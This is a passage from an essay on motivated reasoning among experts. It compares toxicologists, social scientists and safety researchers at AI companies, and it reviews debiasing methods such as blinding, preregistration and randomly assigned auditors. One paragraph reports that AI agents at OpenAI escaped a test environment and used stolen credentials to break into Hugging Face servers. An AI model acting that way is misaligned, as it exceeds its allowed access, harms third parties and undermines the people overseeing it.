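Analytic flexibility is an analyst's freedom to choose among defensible methods that give different answers. A respectable paper could make any of the five choices either way. Breznau and his original colleagues also found that no single choice made much difference. Borjas and Breznau describe a later study, by Saltelli and colleagues (2025), that simulated all the possible choices and found that combinations of them explained much of the variation in results. A reviewer who checked each decision separately might therefore find nothing to object to, even if the author's preferences had influenced the analysis as a whole.

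A rough calculation shows that this takes little searching. The middle 80% of the teams' estimates ran from −0.071 to 0.052. If the estimates followed a bell curve, their standard deviation would be about 0.048. If an analyst tries *k* independent models and reports the one she likes best, her estimate will, on average, be further from the middle as *k* increases.

| Models tried | Average shift towards the preferred answer | Gap between two analysts with opposite wishes |
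|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 3 | 0.041 | 0.081 |
| 5 | 0.056 | 0.112 |

If each team tried three models and reported only its favourite, the gap would be close to the one that Borjas and Breznau reported. In practice teams would need to try more, because models of the same data tend to agree. The teams also reported a median of 12 models rather than one, and nobody recorded which others they had tried and dropped. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may have stopped once they had an appealing result, and such selective stopping requires no intention to mislead.

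Unequal checking can have a similar effect when an analysis contains a mistake. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organisation a coding task in which it was easy to make a simple error. The experiment randomly varied whether the error produced an expected or an unexpected result, and applicants were more likely to catch it when the result was unexpected. They had no reason to want either result, so this is an effect of expectation rather than desire. But an expert who expects her company's product to be safe would likewise be less likely to catch errors that make it look safe, so the errors left in her work would mostly be reassuring.

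### The dispute over the immigration result

When Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke first analysed the experiment in 2022, they concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain why researchers' results differed. Their regression included both researchers' views and their design choices. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hides the effect of views, because views influence results through those choices. Suppose company chemists report lower risks because they tend to choose a threshold dose-response model. Comparing only chemists who chose the same model would show no difference between employers, even though the difference is real.

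That is a good argument, but the new result also has weaknesses. Borjas and Breznau report in their supplement that the gap was about 0.05, with a margin of error of 0.06, when they made no adjustments and counted each team equally. Adjusting for discipline alone raised the gap to 0.10. This adjustment is defensible, since sociologists and economists learn different methods and may also differ in politics. But it makes the finding depend heavily on how one classifies teams by discipline, and only nine teams were anti-immigration.

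Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, objected to this classification. Some categories contained only one team, and a regression can fit such a team's results perfectly whatever its politics, so the team drops out of the comparison. Auspurg and Brüderl say this effectively removed four teams' 80 estimates, which went against the hypothesis. They call it a coding error, and found no significant effect of ideology after correcting it. According to Stats and Society, they tried 84 models, and the effect was clear only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

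Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, denied that there was any coding error and stood by their conclusions. Of the 883 variants they had run for the original article, 88% showed a significant effect, but they counted any P value below 0.10 as significant, where most researchers require 0.05. A post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science criticised this and noted that a table in their reply went up to 0.20. The 88% figure depends on the 0.10 threshold, but the main estimate of 0.085 does not, since its P value was 0.008.

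I think the evidence that researchers' views biased their results is weak, because it relies on a few teams and a contested adjustment. The evidence for analytic flexibility is much stronger, since nobody disputes that 71 competent teams drew very different estimates from the same data. The dispute over bias is another example of this flexibility, because two pairs of experienced researchers analysed one public dataset and reached opposite conclusions.

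Borjas and Breznau could also have used the experiment to test for amplification, but they have not reported doing so. They measured each team's statistical skill and experience of the topic, but used both only as adjustments. When they repeated the analysis using the views of each team's most skilled member, the gap between the two camps was 0.061. If that gap is real, statistical skill did not prevent bias. To show that skill increased the bias, they would need to compare more and less skilled teams with the same views. Anyone could try this with the public data, but splitting the nine anti-immigration teams by skill would leave only four or five in each group.

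## Safety researchers employed by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Safety researchers at AI companies often have both views on AI risk and a financial stake in their employer. The social scientists who analysed the immigration data also had views on their subject, but their pay did not depend on the result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable AI models and also employ people to work out how dangerous those models are. Some test models before release, while others look for ways to make them do what their developers intend or help write the rules they should follow. These researchers know the technology better than almost anyone outside the companies, and many own shares in the company whose products they judge.

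Unlike the chemist, who has to judge a product she has spent years working on, safety researchers at AI companies are hired to look for danger. Finding a serious problem is a professional success for them, so their pride in their work may counteract the financial incentive to play down risks.

### A risk with no track record

Safety researchers judge whether a model is safe enough to release and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in the long run. They use the term "existential risks" for the worst outcomes, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

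Toxicologists disagree about rat studies, but they do at least have rats. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on this scale, so there is no past rate to start from. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers in between. The experts disagreed more about risks with no historical precedent, such as AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe run from effectively zero to 99%, according to Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

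Waiting will not quickly show whose risk estimate is more accurate. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next five years at 2% and another puts it at 20%. Five years without one would be 98% likely on the first estimate and 80% likely on the second. That result would favour the first estimate by only about 1.2 to 1, so both researchers could reasonably keep their opinions.

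Release decisions leave even more room for motivated reasoning, because they also depend on what other companies would do. A reader commenting on Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025) quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who was speaking for himself. Karnofsky imagined an AI that might be able to take over the world and might want to. He would decide whether to stop work on it based on what stopping could achieve. Announcing the halt might persuade governments to regulate, or rivals might laugh and carry on. A researcher who wants her company to continue can easily believe that rivals would carry on, and nobody can prove her wrong.

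### Company staff and academics

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a late-2024 survey of 1,013 experts in the United States, whom Pew found through the programmes of 21 AI conferences. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies.

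This resembles the gap between industry and university toxicologists. The two groups of AI experts had similar confidence in the government, so company staff do not simply trust institutions more. But selection is an especially likely explanation here, since people who think AI companies are irresponsible have a reason not to work for one. Company staff may also know more about what companies do. The question was about companies in general, so an engineer who trusts her own employer but distrusts its rivals could have answered either way.

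The academics are also an imperfect comparison group. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined the affiliations on 58,687 papers about language technology. About 28% had at least one industry author, rising to more than a third in 2024. Only a tenth of those papers came entirely from industry authors. Many academics therefore work with companies, so the gap between the two groups may be smaller than the gap between people with a stake in the industry and people without one.

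*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger survey, in which 4,260 researchers around the world answered questions about the dangers themselves in June and July 2024. When asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI will share human values and stay under human control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

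The 3% figure may leave out people who take the danger seriously, since someone could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about criminals. The figure also depends on how finely one sorts the answers. O'Donovan's team used about 50 categories, with separate ones for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, general fears about safety, and human disempowerment. Together these could account for up to 12% of answers, slightly more than malicious use, though some answers counted in more than one category. An earlier survey asked AI researchers for probabilities instead, and Field reports that roughly 40% of them gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance.

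O'Donovan and colleagues also compared researchers by employer. Those at companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if their jobs made them complacent. But they were also more likely than university researchers to name job losses as their main worry (9% against 7%), which one would not expect if they generally wanted to play down AI's harms. They also worried more about hype (7% against 4%). O'Donovan and colleagues do not list existential risk among the worries that differed by employer.

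### Knowledge of safety research

Field emailed 1,090 people, received 111 replies, and compared safety researchers with other academics and industry staff. The table shows how strongly each group agreed with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. "AGI" here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
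|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, but were slightly less dismissive on the other three statements. These differences mean little, because the published percentages and averages imply that only about 14 industry staff and seven or eight safety researchers answered. The 0.3-point gap on whether the risks are overstated has a margin of error of about 0.7. The safety researchers did answer differently from everyone else, but most of them came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their answers are weak evidence about safety teams at AI companies.

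Field also asked how well people knew some terms from safety research, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as not being switched off. The least worried people knew these terms least well, which is the opposite of what one might expect if expertise helped people explain danger away. But people who fear AI are more likely to read about its dangers. They also coined most of the terms, so someone who has learned the vocabulary has probably absorbed some of their conclusions too.

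Amplification would appear as a more negative relationship between knowledge and worry among company staff than among academics. Field did not report this comparison, and the sample was too small for it. Splitting the 14 industry staff into two groups of seven would give the estimated interaction a margin of error of about 1.4 points on a scale that spans only four.

Saeri and colleagues drew their experts from industry, universities, government and civil society. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They reported the answers only in aggregate, so the study does not show whether company staff agreed with the other experts.

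None of these surveys tests whether cognitive sophistication amplifies motivated reasoning, and none gives separate results for safety researchers at AI companies. The debate over whether to trust those researchers has therefore been mostly about their motives.

### The argument over motives

In a 2024 forum post, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies, argued against doing such research at their laboratories. Ellen argued that respectable safety teams help a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians, whatever the teams achieve. Ellen also argued that working long hours among colleagues paid by the same company makes it hard to keep perspective, and gave the example of a company researcher who offered to read an outline of the problem of controlling AI but never did, apparently for lack of time. Overwork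 may well keep people from hearing outside criticism, but that is different from motivated reasoning.

Other critics point out that many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it. A long pause in AI development would end the work they like, and they tend to conclude that more machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. Staff may also believe that their own company is the most careful. They reason that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, it should be people who worry about the danger. If the staff of three rival companies each believe that their own employer is the most careful, at least two of the groups are wrong.

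Defenders reply that many safety researchers took their jobs because they feared the technology. If so, the selection effect is the opposite of the one suspected among toxicologists, where people less worried about chemicals may have been more likely to join industry. This makes bias harder to detect. Suppose researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 30% when they join a company and at 15% a few years later, while outsiders put it at 10% throughout. A survey taken then would show the staff more worried than outsiders, even if the job had halved their estimate.

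One person replied to Ellen that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge. If worried people refuse to join, they argued, less worried people will take the posts and nobody inside will argue for caution. This may be right, but although worried researchers may make their colleagues more cautious, the colleagues may also make them more relaxed, as in Bénabou's model of groupthink. Neither side had data on which effect is larger.

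Critics of the companies have motives too. A nonprofit that warns of extinction would probably lose donors if it said the danger was small, and its staff would have to accept that they had spent their careers on a mistake. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be unusually worried. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. Company staff usually have far more money at stake than nonprofit staff, but reputation and friendships can matter as much at a small charity as at a large company.

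### One researcher's account

Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, and wrote long reports on how AI might escape human control. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model Claude. In his essay about the move, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and said Anthropic might play an important role in the disaster. He also wrote that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

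Carlsmith evidently did not need to think AI was safe to take a job at Anthropic. But wanting to work there would bias other judgments first. To justify the move, he needed to believe that his own work there would do good, and it helped to believe that the company did too. He believed both, though he was less sure about the company than he would have liked. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do useful things, such as sharing evidence of danger, and that these outweighed the harm it did by speeding up the race between companies. This is a guess about how the world would look without Anthropic, and nobody can check it. A researcher can therefore be frank about the dangers of AI in general and still be biased about their own employer.

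Carlsmith expected the company to be something of an echo chamber and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed. But he refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something that justified the change. That is reasonable, and it means even a large change in his views would not prove bias.

His essay is still useful as evidence because he recorded his opinions just before starting the job. Anyone can compare them with what he writes later, whereas the surveys of toxicologists had no such before-and-after record. The evidence is limited because he is one person, he knows people are watching, and AI itself is changing quickly.

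### Shares

The most heated discussion under Carlsmith's essay was about shares. One reader argued that anyone who evaluates an AI model should make sure they would not lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest but decided to accept the shares for the time being. He wanted to give some of the money away, and to have security, freedom in his later career and the means to help his family. He said he might change his mind once he had experience of the job.

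Another Anthropic employee said the value of their shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and they could hardly remember thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They thought friends, status and the pleasure of being an insider biased them more. Someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it. Experiments on auditors support this doubt, since people with a conflict of interest seemed to believe their own biased assessments. But the experiments cannot show whether this employee was biased.

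Giving shares to charity does not remove the motive. According to the same discussion, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half their shares. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $4 million and pledges half. If the company matches the gift in shares, her charities receive $8 million in all. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost her $200,000 and the charities $800,000. If she cares about the charities, she has at least as much reason as before to hope the company does well.

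In October 2026, Anthropic filed to go public, which would give its employees' shares a public price that can change quickly. In a hypothetical case, an employee with 50,000 shares would gain $500,000 on paper on a day when the price rose by $10. Sums like that are large enough to tempt people, but they aren't evidence that anyone gives in.

One also cannot infer what staff believe from whether they keep their shares, the way Cheng and colleagues could infer bankers' beliefs from their houses. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Her money would be worthless in that case however she invested it, so she should choose investments by how they would do in the other 80% of cases. She might sensibly hold as many AI shares as a colleague who thinks the risk is zero. Some staff may also be unable to sell. The Information's *Anthropic Considers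 Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* describes a plan to let existing shareholders sell some shares in the IPO, and reports that Anthropic was also considering unusually long restrictions on later sales.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October, gave a much milder account of the danger than Carlsmith's. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". He also noted that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its mission. So the staff who gain from a higher share price also have some say over a check on the company. But companies write such documents with lawyers and for investors, so the filing, like Lee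 Raymond's statements at Exxon, is poor evidence of what the company's scientists think.

### How much a motive proves

A motive is a reason to give someone's opinion less weight, but it doesn't show that the opinion is wrong. Fisher took money from tobacco companies, but people still had to examine the data to find out that his objections to the evidence on smoking were mistaken.

An invented example shows how much a known bias should matter. Suppose a company researcher calls safe models safe 95% of the time, but calls dangerous ones safe 60% of the time. A nonprofit researcher has the opposite bias, calling dangerous models dangerous 95% of the time and safe ones dangerous 60% of the time. Before either gives a judgment, the model has a 50% chance of being dangerous.

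| Who speaks, and what they say | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Company researcher: "safe" | 39% |
| Company researcher: "dangerous" | 89% |
| Nonprofit researcher: "dangerous" | 61% |
| Nonprofit researcher: "safe" | 11% |

Each researcher's predictable verdict moves the estimate by only 11 points, compared with 39 for a surprising one. If both give the verdict that suits them, and their errors are independent, the verdicts cancel out and the estimate returns to 50%. An observer who knew only their motives and verdicts would have learned nothing about the model and would have to look at their evidence.

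This is why defenders put so much weight on company staff who warn about AI. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. A warning counts for more if it goes against the speaker's interests, but outsiders cannot always tell whether it does. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay observed that many people think AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business. If fear of a product makes it sound powerful, a general warning may do the company little harm. A warning that its next model is unsafe to release would do it much more harm, so it is better evidence.

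### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The background was an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

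The two sides disagree about why the researchers lost their jobs. OpenAI blamed a "breach of trust", according to an Associated Press story that ABC News published as *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. A week earlier, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

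Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

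Outsiders cannot tell whether the company was protecting secrets or using a secrecy rule to get rid of inconvenient employees without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Neither account suggests that these three had persuaded themselves that AI was safe. They had worked for a leading AI company and were still worried enough to confront it. This makes them counterexamples to the idea that employment always dulls a researcher's concern, though three people who lost their jobs in a dispute are hardly typical.

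The case is more relevant to what the remaining staff will say. In their letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because a researcher who doesn't know exactly which rule her colleagues broke may decide to say less to everyone.

### Belief, silence and departure

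An AI company's safety staff can sound reassuring for three reasons. They may have talked themselves into believing that the company's models are safe, which is motivated reasoning. They may believe that the models are dangerous but keep quiet. Or colleagues who thought the models were dangerous may have left.

The table describes a hypothetical company with 100 safety researchers, 40 of whom would think its next model unsafe if they were unbiased. In each row, a different factor reduces the share who say so publicly to 20%.

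| What happens to the 40 | Say "unsafe" in public | Say "unsafe" in an anonymous survey of staff | The same survey, including people who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 persuade themselves that it is safe | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 keep quiet | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 25 leave | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Public statements look the same in all three rows, whether the cause is silence, biased belief or departure. An anonymous survey of current staff can detect silence, but it cannot distinguish biased belief from departure, because 20% of current staff are worried in both cases (after departures, 15 of the remaining 75). Only a survey that includes former staff can separate all three. The surveys of AI experts did not follow people who had left a company, so they could not do this.

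Safety researchers may stay silent even when no one threatens them. Carlsmith negotiated unusually free terms with Anthropic. He needs the company's approval only for writing about his work there, and can otherwise publish what he likes if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. But he agreed to keep the communications staff informally updated about what he plans to write on AI, and he showed them the essay about his move before he published it. He also expected confidential information, social pressure and lack of time to limit what he said publicly. A less well-known researcher with weaker terms would probably publish less, even if her views hadn't changed.

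Departures can also make sophistication appear to amplify motivated reasoning. Suppose the 100 researchers are 50 veterans and 50 newcomers, and 20 in each group are worried. Veterans have more savings and better job offers elsewhere, so 15 of the worried veterans leave but only 5 of the worried newcomers do. Among those who stay, 5 of the 35 veterans are worried (14%), compared with 15 of the 45 newcomers (33%). A survey of the remaining staff would show that veterans were less worried than newcomers, even though experience had not biased anyone's judgment.

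## Methods for keeping insiders' risk judgments accurate, 1984 to 2026

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular insider is biased, but they may still be able to reduce any bias. Psychologists have tested ways to do this since the 1980s, mostly on students and members of the public. The strongest result comes from a trial with working auditors in India, which changed who hired and paid them rather than trying to change how they thought.

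### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the death penalty experiment, in which students rated a study more highly when they agreed with its conclusion. Telling students to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror, made no difference. They told other students to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had come out the other way. Those students showed no clear bias, and their opinions did not move further apart.

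Telling people to be fair probably fails because most of them think they already are, which is the bias blind spot. The second instruction gives them something specific to check. The chemist from the opening example could ask whether she would have looked into the rats' health if none of them had developed tumours.

Asking people to list alternative outcomes can backfire if they find it hard. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list ways a historical event might have turned out differently. Those who had to list ten thought the real outcome more inevitable than did those who had to list two, apparently because they struggled to reach ten and concluded that there weren't many alternatives. Experts should find such a list easier to write, so expertise may help here, though the experiment didn't test experts.

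A bigger weakness is that Lord and his colleagues supervised their students and told them what to do, whereas an insider has to remember to ask the question herself when she least wants to. The students also had less at stake because they were protecting only an opinion.

### Justifying a judgment to someone else

Another way to make people think harder is to tell them that they will have to explain their reasoning. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in 1999 and found that this works only under rather narrow conditions. As Kunda had noted, people need to be told before they form an opinion. They should not know the audience's views, and the audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reached their answers.

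The last condition comes partly from Tetlock's experiments in the 1980s. Students who knew what their audience believed moved their stated opinions towards it. Those who didn't know couldn't do this, and they gave more thought to both sides. Students who had already committed to a position mostly looked for better ways to defend it.

Companies often break these conditions. The chemist reports to a manager whose hopes for the product she knows, and she may not face a sceptical reviewer until her report is finished. An outside reviewer, named at the start and with no known position on the chemical, would be more useful. Even then, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability mainly corrects errors that come from lack of effort. It can't make up for knowledge that people lack, and it makes some errors worse. For example, people who have to justify a prediction give more weight to irrelevant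 details, presumably because they are trying to use all the information they have.

Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan asked Danish local politicians and members of the public to interpret figures on politically charged subjects, and required some of them to justify their answers. Both groups were biased, but the politicians' bias was harder to correct. Politicians who had to justify their answers relied more on their existing attitudes and less on the figures.

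This is among the more worrying results for the amplification claim, because justifying their positions is part of politicians' job. Practice at argument may have led them to treat the request for reasons as a request to defend their side. But politicians also hold stronger views than most people and answer to voters, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of skill. A company scientist who spends much of her time defending products to regulators might resemble politicians more than a colleague who works only in the laboratory does.

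### Clearer figures

If people fall back on their beliefs when evidence is hard to interpret, making the evidence easier to interpret should help. *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a European version of the gun table, which showed whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. British participants tried to interpret the table, then saw it again with some help. The main analysis covered people with especially high or low scores on a scale of authoritarian and traditional values.

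In the first experiment, people were about 21 percentage points more accurate on their first attempt when the correct answer suited their values. They were then given a written explanation of how to work out the percentages, including the answers. The published averages imply that the gap fell to about 11 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the researchers printed the percentages in the table itself, and the gap fell from 26 points to 8, a statistically clear improvement.

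The bias shrank in both experiments, so their results differ less than they first appear to. But putting the percentages where people would see them seems to have worked better than giving them a paragraph they could skip. Neither experiment had a control group that saw the same table twice without help, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

Numeracy did not make people more biased in either experiment, but highly numerate people were less accurate when the subject was political. In the first experiment, they were right 89% of the time about a skin cream and 68% of the time about prayer rooms, while the least numerate did no worse on prayer rooms than on the skin cream. A clearer table may therefore restore the most accuracy among highly numerate people.

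A method can also make people more accurate without making them less biased. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* compared tables with number lines, in which coloured bars of equal length show the proportions. Accuracy was 75% higher with the number lines, but they helped about as much whether or not the data suited people's politics.

Experts have to interpret ranges more often than tables. Gustafsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Nathan Dieckmann and others, in which a forecast said that a law allowing people to carry concealed guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. People who liked guns thought the higher numbers were more likely, and people who disliked guns thought the lower ones were. This bias was much smaller when a graph showed that the middle of the range was most likely. A risk assessor could add a similar graph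 to a range of cancer risks, but only if the evidence shows which part of the range is most likely. Scientists disagree about that for low doses, so a graph of those risks would have to take a side in the dispute.

### Why disclosure can backfire

Journals, hospitals and governments usually deal with conflicts of interest by requiring people to disclose them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested disclosure in 2005 with jars of coins. One participant, the guesser, saw a jar briefly from a distance and had to guess its value. Another, the adviser, could study the jar more closely and sent the guesser a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers earned more for high guesses knew about that incentive.

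| Average, to the nearest dollar | Adviser's suggestion | Guesser's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser paid for accuracy | $16 | $14 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest led the guessers to discount the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers also raised their advice by $4, so the guessers' estimates ended up higher than without disclosure. The guessers also made larger errors and earned less, while the advisers earned more.

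Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons why the advisers exaggerated. They may have expected the guessers to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate, and they may have felt freer to exaggerate because the guessers had been warned. The guessers had no good way of knowing how much to discount the advice.

These advisers were exaggerating to strangers about a jar of coins, which is different from misjudging a carcinogen, and they had no professional reputation to lose. Requiring disclosure can also help by leading people to avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could turn down a conflicting incentive often did so if they would have to disclose it. That option matters for an AI researcher deciding whether to accept shares, but it is of little use to the chemist, whose conflict comes from her salary.

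### Fixing the method or hiding the result

An insider who is free to choose how to analyze the data can keep trying different analyses until she likes the answer. Researchers can remove much of that freedom by preregistering, which means publishing their analysis plan before they have the data.

Requiring researchers to register a trial's main outcome in advance may make a large difference to the results they report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, when registration was not required, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit. Afterwards, 2 of 25 (8%) did. Registration was not assigned at random, and the most effective treatments may have come first, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

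The value of preregistration depends on when people write the plan and whether they stick to it. In *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, the researchers registered their plan after they had collected and analysed data from 429 of their 1,000 participants. Gustafsson and colleagues registered theirs but later changed how they divided people by ideology. Both teams disclosed this, so readers can allow for it. A company that keeps its plans private could do the same without anyone knowing.

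Scientists can also hide the result from themselves. Physicists sometimes have a computer add a secret number to their measurements and subtract it only after they have settled every detail of the analysis. In a blind reading of the dioxin slides, the pathologists wouldn't know which rats had received the chemical. A pathologist who was reluctant to call a growth a tumour would then be equally reluctant for treated and untreated rats, and much of the effect of that reluctance on the comparison would cancel out.

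Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues measured the effect of blinding in a 2012 review of 21 clinical trials. In each trial, some trained assessors knew which treatment patients had received and others did not, so the review could compare their judgments. On outcomes that called for subjective judgment, the assessors who knew exaggerated the benefit by 36% on average, measured by the odds ratio. The review doesn't show whether they hoped the treatment would work or only expected it to, but blinding protects against both.

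Neither blinding nor preregistration helps when an analyst can predict which method will favour her. An industry chemist knows before seeing any tumour counts that a threshold model will give a lower risk at small doses than a linear one, so she can write the threshold model into her plan a year in advance. Either someone without her stake needs to choose the model, or she needs to report the results under both.

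### Giving the data to several teams

A company could also ask several teams to analyse the same data separately, as in the immigration experiment. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records of football matches and asked whether referees were more likely to send off players with darker skin. The teams' estimates of the odds of being sent off ranged from slightly lower for darker-skinned players to almost three times as high. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Neither the teams' expertise nor what they had expected to find explained the differences.

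Averaging the teams' answers corrects a bias only if they don't all share it. Suppose each team's error has two parts: a lean *B* that all the teams have in common, and a separate error with a standard deviation of *σ*. For the average of *n* teams,

typical error = √(*B*² + *σ*² ÷ *n*)

If the teams share a bias of 10 points and their separate errors are 20, the typical error of their combined estimate is 22 points for one team, 14 for four and 11 for sixteen, and it never falls below 10. Adding more teams from the same company would make the estimate settle on an answer that was still wrong. The method needs people with different employers, preferably including some who would like the opposite answer.

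### The environmental auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must have a yearly environmental audit. Traditionally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too much pollution could expect to lose the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in 2013.

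The trial lasted two years and covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for the new system and left the others under the old one. They made several changes together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of the factories and repeated some of the measurements.
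- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

The researchers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system to check the auditors' reports. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the researchers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit.

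Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully only in the factories where they were randomly assigned and paid by the fund. This rules out the possibility that the new system merely attracted more honest people. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

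The trial provides much stronger evidence that an employer can influence what an expert reports than the surveys of toxicologists do. It is weaker evidence about what experts believe. Wishful thinking might lead someone to read a dial a little low, but it would not naturally produce so many readings just under a legal limit, so many of the auditors must have known that their numbers were false. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random should also reduce the motive for self-deception, because they are no longer rewarded for pleasing the client, but the trial didn't measure that.

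Because the changes were made together, their separate effects are unknown. The rechecks may have been essential, since a randomly assigned auditor on a flat fee could otherwise have made up the figures without visiting the plant. Rechecking was possible only because a second technician could take a probe reading in the same chimney.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring outside evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires, among other things, that evaluators be independent, meaning they shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. It also announced that staff from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, were getting access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR,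 Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

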